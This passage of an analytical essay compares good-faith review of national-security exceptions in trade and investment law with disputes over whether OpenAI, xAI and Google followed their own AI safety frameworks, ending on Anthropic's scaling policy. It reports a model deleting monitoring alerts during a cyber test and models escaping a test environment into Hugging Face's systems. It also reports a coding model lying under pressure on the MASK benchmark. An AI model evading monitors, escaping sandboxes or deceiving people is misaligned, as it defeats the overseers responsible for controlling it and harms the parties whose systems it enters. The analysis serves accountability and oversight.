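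The United States took part on Colombia's side and argued that the footnote barred even a good-faith review, and that only the two governments could ensure that neither abused the clause. The negotiating minutes supported this argument, since an American negotiator had told the Colombians that "[t]he invocation of that exception is not subject to court review". The tribunal replied that the minutes showed at best one party's intention. Colombia's own remarks at the talks had concerned the GATT, and when Colombia first invoked the clause, it had itself asked for a review limited to good faith.

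The arbitrators asked what an investor could do if a state invoked the clause in bad faith. The American representative said that the United States had no specific process in mind, but that the investor could turn to its home government. The investors in this case were American, and their home government was arguing for the other side at the hearing. It may have had good reasons, but an investor can hardly rely on a government that expects to need the same clause itself.

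### How much of good faith survived

The tribunal adopted what it called a "light-touch" good-faith review and borrowed the plausibility test from the WTO panel in Russia's case. Colombia's stated interest was the fight against organised crime, money laundering and drug trafficking. The investors objected that Colombia had called this interest "public welfare" earlier in the case and had merely relabelled it. The tribunal answered that fighting organised crime had always been the purpose of the forfeiture law, and that a criminal investigation can reveal a more serious threat as it develops.

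The investors disputed the link between the seizure and that interest, arguing that Colombia had brought no criminal charges against them and had left the alleged criminals' own proceeds alone. The tribunal considered it irrelevant that another measure might have served the purpose better. The seizure only had to be capable of serving the purpose "on [its] face", and the land's history satisfied that test. The tribunal said it would have struggled to see a link if the seizure had had no connection in place, time or people to the campaign against organised crime. It did not find that the investors had done anything wrong, and it left them free to pursue their case, including any right to compensation, in the Colombian courts.

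This is a weaker check than the one France passed in Djibouti v. France, where the French judge cited the security exception in writing when she refused to send the file. Colombia called its seizure a security measure more than five years later, and the tribunal held that the treaty set no deadline for doing so. The investors had objected, on a fair reading of "considers necessary", that a state cannot consider a measure necessary for an interest it has not yet identified. The tribunal answered that the footnote refers to invoking the exception "in an arbitral proceeding". That answer addresses when a state may plead the exception more than it addresses what the state believed when it acted.

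Commentators have also criticised the tribunal for reviewing too much. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Angel Samuel Seda and Others v. Colombia* (2024) finds the footnote even more striking than the self-judging words, because it suggests a barrier to judicial review. Völkerrechtsblog's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* argues that the tribunal set a threshold for non-justiciability that the text could not have met, and so restricted states' freedom while claiming to respect it.

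The criticism is strong, because an instruction to find that an exception applies does not give a tribunal the power to find that it doesn't. The tribunal also applied the same test it would have applied without the footnote, so the footnote had no effect. A better defence of the result is that the duty to "find" arises only when a party has really invoked the exception, and that an invocation in bad faith is not a real one. The award comes close to this argument when it refers to an exception "invoked properly". But the same reasoning would probably fail under the Belarus annex, which also puts the decision to invoke beyond review. A tribunal that followed the ICSID award in reviewing good faith under the American wording would therefore have little ground for doing so under the Indian wording.

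Colombia won, and the review cost it little. The investors attributed only about $1.1 million of their $21.3 million in costs to the security defence, although they complained that it had prolonged the case by more than a year. The tribunal made each side pay its own lawyers because Colombia had raised the defence so late.

### The American proposal of March 2026

In March 2026, shortly before a conference of trade ministers in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States asked the WTO's members to adopt an authoritative interpretation of the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT and of the matching exceptions in the agreements on services and intellectual property. Under this interpretation, each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations, was present. If a member invoked the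 exception in a dispute, the panel would not review the invocation but only note it in its report.

The proposal would eliminate every step of the test used in Russia's case, including the objective condition. The American paper argues that governments have the right and the responsibility to protect their countries, and says that many other members have taken the same position when questioned about their own security measures. It also argues that lawsuits about security involve a trade organisation in political disputes and damage it as a place to negotiate, and that many bilateral and regional agreements, even between close allies, already leave these judgments to governments. Finally, it argues that litigation is futile because no government will withdraw a measure it believes its security requires.

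The argument that review is futile has the most evidence, since the United States kept its metal tariffs and its Hong Kong marking rule after losing. But the United States created part of that evidence itself by blocking Appellate Body appointments, which keeps such rulings from taking effect. A ruling can also matter when the loser rejects it, as Qatar's ruling against Saudi Arabia may have mattered in the two countries' talks.

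The bilateral agreements are more ambiguous evidence. If "which it considers" already excluded review, the United States would not have needed a footnote in 2006. American lawyers can reply that the footnote begins "[f]or greater certainty", so it only clarifies what the words already meant.

Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, argues that a fully self-judging exception would create a "zone of immunity" for industrial policy that only members with enough geopolitical weight could use. Every member would have the same legal right, but a small country that called its steel subsidies or import bans a security matter would face pressure from larger partners and could do little if one of them did the same. Her own figures complicate this argument. Members have appealed more than thirty panel reports to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear them, and developing countries made more than half of those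 appeals. Weaker members do use escape routes when they exist, though her count of developing countries includes China, which is not a weak member.

Adopting the American reading through a binding interpretation also faces a procedural obstacle. The WTO's founding agreement lets three-quarters of the members adopt such interpretations, but not to get around the rules on amendment. The panel in Russia's case found that the American reading would leave the list of circumstances with no purpose, so opponents could argue that adopting it would be an amendment.

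After the Yaoundé conference, the chair of the WTO's General Council opened a new phase of reform talks in late June 2026 and appointed facilitators. Naidu lists four workstreams: decision-making, development, the "level playing field" and foundational issues. None is devoted to security, and talks on dispute settlement continue separately in the Dispute Settlement Body. When Naidu published her analysis on 10 July, the United States was still pushing for the self-judging reading, which had not become a rule.

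### Paying for the exception

Maruyama and Wolff (2023), both former general counsels of the US Trade Representative's office, propose a compromise in *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*. Wolff was also later a deputy director-general of the WTO. They think the United States will not accept binding dispute settlement again unless security decisions are beyond review, and that other members will not tolerate an exception that a government can use merely by invoking it. Under their plan, no panel would rule on whether a security measure was justified, but any member it harmed could immediately raise trade barriers against the member that took it.

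The proposal is based on how trade agreements work. Each member opens its market in return for access to the others' markets. A government that closes part of its market for security reasons takes back part of what it gave in that exchange, whatever its motives, so the other side should be able to take back something of similar value. Trade lawyers call this rebalancing.

The Biden administration made a related suggestion in December 2024, in a paper quoted in IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*. It also asked for an authoritative interpretation that would leave security judgments to governments, but it told affected members to bring a "non-violation" claim. Such a claim argues that a measure, even if lawful, has deprived the complaining member of a benefit it could reasonably expect from the agreement. If the claim succeeds, the member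 that imposed the measure does not have to withdraw it but should offer an adjustment, which may include compensation. This is slower than Maruyama and Wolff's plan because the affected member has to win a case first. Maruyama and Wolff had noted in 2023 that members rarely use non-violation claims and that the United States had only hinted at them, without explaining how they would work for security.

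The security section of the 2026 proposal does not mention non-violation claims or rebalancing. The IELP Blog asked whether the Trump administration still regarded such claims as the proper remedy and whether the 2024 guidelines were still under consideration. Without such a remedy, the affected member gets neither a ruling nor anything in return.

Suppose country B sells $400 million of steel a year to country A. A imposes a 25% tariff on it, citing security, and B's sales fall by $160 million a year, to $240 million. B buys $800 million of machinery a year from A. If a 10% duty by B would reduce those purchases by a fifth, A's exporters would lose $160 million a year in sales, restoring the balance. The table compares the rules using these invented figures and assumes that members comply with rulings.

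| Rule | A's security reason is genuine | A's security reason is a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a panel | B bears the loss | A must withdraw the tariff |
| American proposal of 2026, with no other remedy | B bears the loss | B bears the loss |
| Rebalancing without a ruling | B may impose the 10% duty | B may impose the 10% duty |

A drawback of rebalancing is that it treats honest and dishonest governments alike, because no one judges which they are. It still discourages pretexts to some extent, because a government that wants to please its steelmakers will now face complaints from its machinery makers. It is also quick. If a panel case took three years, B would lose $480 million in the meantime, and WTO remedies would not cover any of it.

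The plan works badly for small countries. If B bought only $50 million of goods from A, even a complete ban would offset less than a third of B's loss. Naidu makes the same point about trade retaliation in general, arguing that a country with a small market cannot hurt a large one enough to change its behaviour. Rebalancing also doesn't compensate B's steelmakers, who are still $160 million short, and it makes machinery more expensive for B's factories.

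A harder case is a country sanctioned for attacking its neighbour. Under a rule that applies regardless of who was right, it could lawfully retaliate against every government that sanctioned it. Maruyama and Wolff could answer that such a country will retaliate anyway, as Russia did with its food bans in 2014, but the rule would give it a legal right to retaliate that it now has to argue for.

A and B might still disagree about the amount, with B claiming $300 million and A admitting to $100 million. Somebody would have to decide, but they could do so by estimating trade flows, as WTO arbitrators already do when a losing member fails to comply, and would not need to see any intelligence files.

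The investors in Seda similarly argued that the security clause protected Colombia's seizure from reversal but not from a claim for money. The tribunal rejected this argument, partly because it would make the clause useless. Tribunals normally order compensation for an unlawful expropriation rather than the return of the property, so Colombia would owe the same amount with or without the clause. In trade law, the usual remedy is to withdraw the measure, so a state that pays and keeps its tariff gains something from a security exception. Compensation is therefore a more natural substitute for review in trade than in investment, which also weakens Ma's proposal to pay foreign investors.

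### Eichberger's thesis

Eichberger, a scholar of international law, sees a pattern in which states respond to each step towards review by redrafting their clauses to try to take the decision back. After the World Court reviewed American security measures in the Nicaragua case, the United States began to write "it considers necessary" into its treaties. As courts came to accept that they could still review whether a state invoked such a clause in good faith, some states added wording that requires tribunals to accept the invocation. The 2026 proposal looks like another such attempt, since it would let governments decide for themselves whether they meet the condition on which the United States lost in Nicaragua.

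The first clauses that exclude review came before the rulings they are supposed to answer. India's agreement with Singapore dates from June 2005 and Peru's with the United States from April 2006. The LG&E tribunal made its passing remark about good faith in October 2006, and the International Court of Justice applied good faith to a self-judging clause in 2008. The Nicaragua judgment came earlier, in 1986, but the 1995 US treaty with Albania still had the old wording. The drafters of the India and Peru agreements may have anticipated review, because in May 2005 a tribunal had rejected Argentina's claim to judge for itself. Similarly, the 2026 proposal restates a position that the United States held long before any panel ruled against it.

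Many states also accepted review without redrafting anything, as Eichberger acknowledges. Most of the governments that made arguments in Russia's case supported some form of review, and Russia praised the report. Saudi Arabia told its panel that it had no problem with a good-faith test. Some recent investment treaties forbid a party to apply its security exception arbitrarily. The thesis describes a determined minority of states, but that minority includes the member with the most power to obstruct the WTO.

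Some states have accepted review in one setting and resisted it in another. Singapore signed the non-justiciable annex with India, yet at the WTO it accepted that a panel could ask whether a measure was capricious. Australia agreed to the "shall find" wording with Korea in 2014, but a few years later it wanted the panel in Russia's case to require a "sufficient nexus" between a measure and the interest behind it. A government may reasonably want more review of its rivals than of its friends, but it can get that only by negotiating each treaty with the other state. An AI developer can rewrite its own safety framework without anyone's consent.

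## OpenAI, xAI and Google on what their own safety rules required

A developer can also dispute what its framework requires without changing the text. OpenAI did so in February 2026, when critics accused it of releasing a coding model without safeguards its framework required. Six months earlier, xAI had released a model that exceeded a numerical limit in its framework. Also in February 2026, Google faced questions about whether an upgrade to its Gemini model needed new safety tests. No court has ruled on these disputes or applied the 2019 good-faith test to them, so what follows is a reconstruction.

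### OpenAI's requirement and its explanation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI must then protect the model against theft and misuse. Wide use by OpenAI's own staff ("large-scale internal deployment") also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which are meant to stop a model with aims of its own from escaping human control.

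GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, a safety report published on 5 February 2026, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the High threshold. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, because it had passed all three tests used as indicators and the company could not rule out the capability.

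OpenAI argued in a note that its framework did not require the misalignment safeguards, and did not claim to have them in place. It said it had "recently realized" that the wording was "ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that the safeguards applied to every internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but not in real time, and it conceded that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report, the internal document that has to show why a set of safeguards is sufficient.

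The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to realize a serious threat such as a cyberattack. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. It added that it had no robust test for the ability and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that models complete by typing commands into a terminal.

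### The allegation and the replies

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework and therefore a new California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that a spokesperson said OpenAI was confident it had complied. The spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", according to proxy evaluations and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

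Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan, and that to him the text "doesn't look ambiguous". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since the model's less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company write whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, and only forbids violating the plan or lying about it.

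The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Purpose and timing

The 2019 test fits this dispute imperfectly. The WTO panel deferred to Russia on what Russia's security required, but it decided for itself what Article XXI meant. OpenAI wanted others to accept its reading of its own framework. The framework's one provision resembling a self-judging clause gives the Safety Advisory Group the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. Nobody doubted that it covered GPT-5.3-Codex, and the provision does not extend to what the safeguards table means. A court with authority over the framework would therefore probably interpret the table without deferring to OpenAI. Asking only whether OpenAI read the table in good faith is more generous to the company than that.

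OpenAI did much better than Russia at stating its purpose. The framework explains that a model with long-range autonomy could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk if it could also evade monitoring or escape a sandbox (an isolated test environment). The card adds that such a model might copy itself out of OpenAI's systems or sabotage the company's research. That is a real safety interest, stated in enough detail for an outsider to compare the company's conduct with it. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the release, which Nolan describes as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding. The company could have had that motive and still read the framework honestly, but the motive is a reason to look closely at when the reading appeared.

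OpenAI announced its reading ten months after it published the framework, in the document that presented the model. The disputed safeguards concern use inside the company, so OpenAI needed to have settled what they required before that announcement, by the time its staff began using the model on a large scale. A company is bound to attract suspicion if it finds an ambiguity just when the plainer reading would stop it.

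The best evidence that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity is a post by one of its harshest critics, AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, the day the framework came out, called the framework "totally inadequate". It said the framework "probably" required misalignment safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity, and a footnote added that they might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy. AI Lab Watch had no reason to help OpenAI and published the post long before anyone had a stake in the answer.

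This shows that an honest reader could have understood the text as OpenAI later did, but not that OpenAI understood it that way in 2025. OpenAI's internal records might show that, because it promises in the framework to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and the reasons for them. A dated memorandum in which the group adopted the narrower reading before staff began using the model would help OpenAI as much as the French judge's document helped France in Djibouti v. France. Without one, OpenAI could still cite the Seda award, in which the tribunal excused Colombia's late invocation, but that is the most lenient ruling on timing in the case law.

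### Fit between the reading and the purpose

The framework's table has columns for the capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column. OpenAI can argue that the safeguards are meant to address the risks listed beside them. If a model can threaten the company's controls only when it is autonomous, safeguards against that threat serve no purpose for a model that is not autonomous.

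The critics can answer that the safeguards column contains other conditions but not this one. The duty to guard against misuse applies only to external deployment, and the misalignment duty only to large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI evidently knew how to limit a duty when it wanted to. The CMS tribunal reasoned similarly that states say so expressly when they intend to judge necessity for themselves.

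A second table also makes OpenAI's reading harder to defend. It lists requiring a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any field. If the cybersecurity row also depends on autonomy, it adds little to that rule. The panel in Russia's case used a similar argument against Russia's reading of Article XXI. The argument is weaker here because the second table lists a report as a "potential" response, whereas the cybersecurity row requires the safeguards themselves.

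The other passage lists claims that can show that a misaligned model would be safe, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. Under this passage, OpenAI would argue and support that claim in a Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group would then judge whether the argument was good enough. OpenAI instead treated the model's lack of autonomy as a reason for not needing a report.

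The critics' reading fits the text better, but OpenAI's is close enough to the safeguards' purpose that it would pass a plausibility test. In practice, the critics' reading put the burden on OpenAI to show that the model lacked dangerous autonomy, whereas OpenAI's own reading let it go ahead as long as it had no good evidence that the model was autonomous.

### Evidence on autonomy

OpenAI's own system card contains some of the strongest evidence against its conclusion. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, up from 8 for its immediate predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after "tens of hours of analysis".

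In one of the simulations, the model set off alarms while attacking a network. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI had not intended this route to exist and closed it. The model then kept trying similar methods without success. The misalignment safeguards are meant to contain attempts to get around monitoring, although in this test the model had instructions to attack.

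Other results support OpenAI's position. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular used to test planning and recovery from errors. In Irregular's other tests, it often gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and the testers had to restart it. It also failed the simulations with the toughest defences. Working for many hours is not enough to meet the framework's definition of long-range autonomy, which requires a model to be able to complete a serious attack without human direction, deceiving people where necessary.

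OpenAI reported a score of 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.0, the proxy test it named, up from 64% for the previous Codex model. But it also said it lacked a robust threshold for autonomy, and without one, no score on the test can show whether a model is autonomous.

OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It could not be sure whether the model was dangerous in cybersecurity, so it assumed the model was. It could not reliably measure the model's autonomy either, but it assumed the model lacked it. The model had met every indicator for cybersecurity, while the internal experts thought it lacked autonomy, which could justify the difference. But OpenAI had set no indicators for autonomy that the model could have met, even though it had named autonomy as a subject for research in April 2025.

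### Where the two standards part

OpenAI would probably pass good-faith review. It stated a safety purpose, a hostile outsider had thought its reading possible, and it had some evidence for its factual claim. It also published the facts its critics used against it: the note on the wording, the lack of a robust test and the limits of its monitoring. A company trying to deceive the public would more likely have left these out.

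OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as lacking long-range autonomy would probably fail the kind of reasonableness review that the World Court applied to Japan's whaling programme. A reviewer would ask whether the evidence made the decision reasonable, given the aim of keeping control over the model. OpenAI had no proper test of autonomy, much as Japan had no proper study of non-lethal methods, and it did not explain in the system card why its proxies were good enough. The mixed results would also count against OpenAI.

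Schill and Briese's procedural version of good faith falls between the two. They would ask whether OpenAI had investigated the facts properly, which depends on what the Safety Advisory Group saw. If the group considered the failed scenarios, the government's findings and the deleted alerts, and recorded why it still thought the model lacked autonomy, OpenAI might pass. If the group only noted the TerminalBench score, OpenAI would be in much the same position as the French judge whose assessment Judge Keith found too general.

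### The Hugging Face break-in and the Critical threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to several experts, the models appeared to have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had committed to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

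A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

Johnston thought the models crossed the threshold on a plain reading, but he saw room for dispute about the first route. It was unclear whether the break-in involved flaws of every severity, and OpenAI might argue that the model had to show it could take deep control of an operating system. The word "many" is another obstacle, because one break-in cannot show what a model could do to many systems. The critics' case is stronger under the second route, because it mentions neither severity nor the number of systems. Their case there depends on whether the strategy was novel, whether the targets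 were well defended and how much direction the models had.

OpenAI could already have removed the doubt in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document in use by May 2026 that the company names as its framework under Californian law. The document repeats the Critical definition almost word for word as its highest tier for cyberattacks. It doesn't explain "all severity levels", but it adds examples, including the autonomous discovery and exploitation of unknown vulnerabilities and "sustained end-to-end operations without human intervention". These examples resemble what the critics said had happened, and they would make it harder for OpenAI to insist on the narrowest reading.

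Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the Critical designation, and Nolan asked the company specific questions about it. OpenAI did not answer them. A spokesperson called the break-in "unprecedented" and said that OpenAI was reviewing it with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

Under the 2019 test, a party must explain its position well enough for a reviewer to assess it, and OpenAI had said nothing about whether the models met the definition. A few days' silence during an investigation is not bad faith, and a careful inquiry is part of what Schill and Briese would ask for. But the commitment to halt applies while the questions are unresolved. If a developer could continue until it finished its review, it would gain more by delaying the review than by justifying its position. The fairest reading of good faith here is that OpenAI could take time to decide, as long as it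 paused the models in the meantime.

### OpenAI's February reading in July

The break-in also revived the argument about misalignment safeguards, and Johnston asked in Nolan's article "where are the safeguards now." In February, OpenAI had argued that a model treated as High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards once it also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and the models in the break-in had reportedly operated on their own for days.

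Even a lenient standard has some force here. A reviewer who accepted OpenAI's reading in February could have held the company to it in July, just as the WTO panel held Saudi Arabia to its own stated policy. OpenAI could then no longer have relied on the absence of autonomy, but it might still have argued that the safeguards were in place by then, or that using models in an evaluation was not large-scale internal deployment.

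The July events are poor evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex itself, which was an older and weaker model, but they do bear on how far OpenAI's tests could be trusted. A reviewer should judge the February decision by what OpenAI knew at the time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI had paused access to that model and developed new evaluations.

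### The pause in August

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a different, then unreleased model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached this conclusion the night before from internal evaluations and expert assessments. It thus applied the same cautious rule to the Critical threshold that it had applied to the High threshold in February. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the break-in, so the announcement did not answer Calvin's question.

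OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while smaller-scale training continued. Fortune describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any part of its development over safety concerns.

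Whether this was a halt in "further development" depends on how strictly one reads the phrase. A strict reader would say that OpenAI stopped only some of its training, and only for a fixed two weeks, whereas the framework requires a halt until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. A lenient reader would reply that the company had found only that Critical capability was possible, and that it could specify safeguards in practice before publishing them in a new framework.

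OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and expanded the automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, the company halts the process that triggered it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

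The pause would easily pass a plausibility test, since stopping training while strengthening controls serves the purpose of the rule. Under reasonableness review, OpenAI would have to show what standard it had set for a Critical model and why the new measures met it before the two weeks ended. Its framework contained no such standard. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but in August 2026 it was updating it after concluding that one might already have done so.

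According to eWeek, OpenAI's formal review of the break-in was still pending on 19 August. In November, California sued the company over the break-in, but no court has decided whether the models were Critical.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's dispute concerned a number, which left much less to interpret. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August 2025, makes it a condition of deployment that a model have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a benchmark that measures whether a model will contradict what it appears to believe when someone puts pressure on it to do so. In one example, a tester tells the model that it is a marketing assistant for a zoo and asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the same question neutrally. If the model claims to have mammoths under pressure but denies it when asked neutrally, its first answer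 counts as a lie.

Six days later, xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which lists a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9% for the new coding model, almost 22 points above the limit. xAI said it intended the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It added that the model was weaker than Grok 4, its main model at the time, in skills that could help an attacker, and that it considered the overall risk low.

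AI Lab Watch pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the limit applied to deployment "full stop, not conditional on capabilities or use case". The Information reported the violation in September and quoted Stein-Perlman, who accused xAI of breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly". The accusation of secrecy is only partly fair, because xAI published the figure that proved the breach but did not mention the limit alongside it.

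A reviewer would hardly need the good-faith steps, because the limit works as an objective condition. Both numbers come from xAI, and nothing in the limit lets the company decide which models it covers. xAI's best textual argument is that the framework says it "may utilize" the thresholds, which suggests that the company never meant to bind itself. That argument might defeat a legal claim, but only by treating the promise as empty, and Lauterpacht objected that the French declaration was empty in the same way.

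The framework also gives xAI a discretion that it did not use. Under the section on deployment, the expected benefits of some types of release may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. The framework's example is a model with dangerous hacking skills that xAI might release to trusted users if it helped defenders more than attackers. xAI could have said that a coding tool was such a release and explained its benefits, and a reviewer applying the 2019 test might well have accepted that. In the model card, however, xAI said that the MASK result was not a serious concern and did not weigh it against the benefits of release.

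That reason probably does not fit the purpose of the limit. xAI used MASK to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and a coding agent that edits files and runs programs may pose more of that risk than a chatbot does. Gallagher makes this point for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI had also said in the card that it ran the test because people could use the model for general chat, but it then discounted the result because it did not expect many to do so.

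A better defence, which xAI did not make, is that MASK may be a poor measure of the danger. AI Lab Watch argued that it mostly shows whether a model puts helpfulness above honesty when a prompt asks it to support a false claim, which has little to do with whether the model secretly pursues its own goals. It also thought the limit far too high, because the answers that aren't lies include evasions as well as honest answers. Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, lied in 63% of cases, answered honestly in 14% and evaded or gave no clear answer in the rest. If MASK scores have little to do with control, releasing Grok Code Fast 1 may not have been especially dangerous. That would be a reason to change the rule before the release, but it does not show that xAI followed the rule it had.

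xAI's later conduct does not help its reading. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, it kept the same limit and added no exception for coding models, although the dispute had shown that it needed one. It seems to have taken the number seriously for other releases. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for a later xAI model, gives a MASK dishonesty rate of 0.47, and Gallagher puts Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%. Both are just under the limit. This could be a coincidence, or xAI may have trained the models until they passed, in which case the scores say less about their honesty in general.

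xAI then removed the number from its rules for accepting risk. Under its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June, the company goes ahead if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework follows a European code of practice and covers more kinds of risk than its predecessor, so the August dispute may not have caused the change. The effect is similar to adding "it considers" to a treaty. In 2025 anyone could compare 71.9 with 50, but under the new text a critic of a similar release would have to show that xAI's overall judgment was dishonest or unreasonable.

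### Google's upgrade to Deep Think

The question in Google's case was whether it had released a new model. Deep Think is a mode of Gemini that uses more computation on each question. On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgraded version, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's safety framework requires evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

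The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so Google's evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after upgrading Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had run on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, and that people had used the new model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

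The inference is reasonable but unproven, and it comes from the group that made the complaint. A release one week later suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly ready on 12 February, but it does not show which model was answering Deep Think's users. The jump in the score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Deep Think works longer on each question and would probably have beaten the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro even without an upgrade. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would better show what the upgrade changed.

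Google's first answer would not be enough even if it were true. The commitment, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on whether an update materially improves performance, and an update can do that without replacing the underlying model. To rely on its old evaluations, Google would have to explain why the improvement was not material or why it did not affect the dangerous capabilities those evaluations measured.

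The second answer is a better defence. If Google ran suitable tests before 12 February, it may have done what the quoted commitment required, whichever model Deep Think was using. The remaining complaint would be that it did not publish the results, but the quoted words require evaluations and do not mention publication. A duty to publish would need a specific basis in Google's framework or in law, as France's duty to give reasons did.

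A test of honesty could be more useful here than in OpenAI's case, because the dispute includes a question of fact. Google's records would show which model served Deep Think's users that week. If it was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first answer was false, and a reviewer would want to know whether the spokesperson was mistaken or meant to mislead. If it was Gemini 3 Pro, the accusation is much weaker.

Under good-faith review, Google would otherwise need little more than a record, made before the launch, of the additional evaluations and its conclusions from them. Under reasonableness review, it would also have to show that the tests covered the improved abilities and that the results supported the decision to launch. Google has publicly stated its conclusion, but not what it tested, when it ran the tests or which thresholds it used. It could provide most of these details in a dated summary without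 revealing anything useful to an attacker.

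## Anthropic's scaling policy and the power to rewrite a commitment

OpenAI and Google defended their conduct by arguing about what their existing rules required. Anthropic instead replaced its rules in February 2026. It dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and it announced and explained the change.

### The promise before 2026

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version of Anthropic's safety framework before the rewrite, described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 included protecting a model's weights from non-state thieves, and ASL-4 would extend that protection to state-level attackers. A model that reached the AI R&D-5 threshold,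 meaning it could cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, required at least ASL-4 security.

Anthropic took on the burden of proof. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. If it then could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause training any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was ready.

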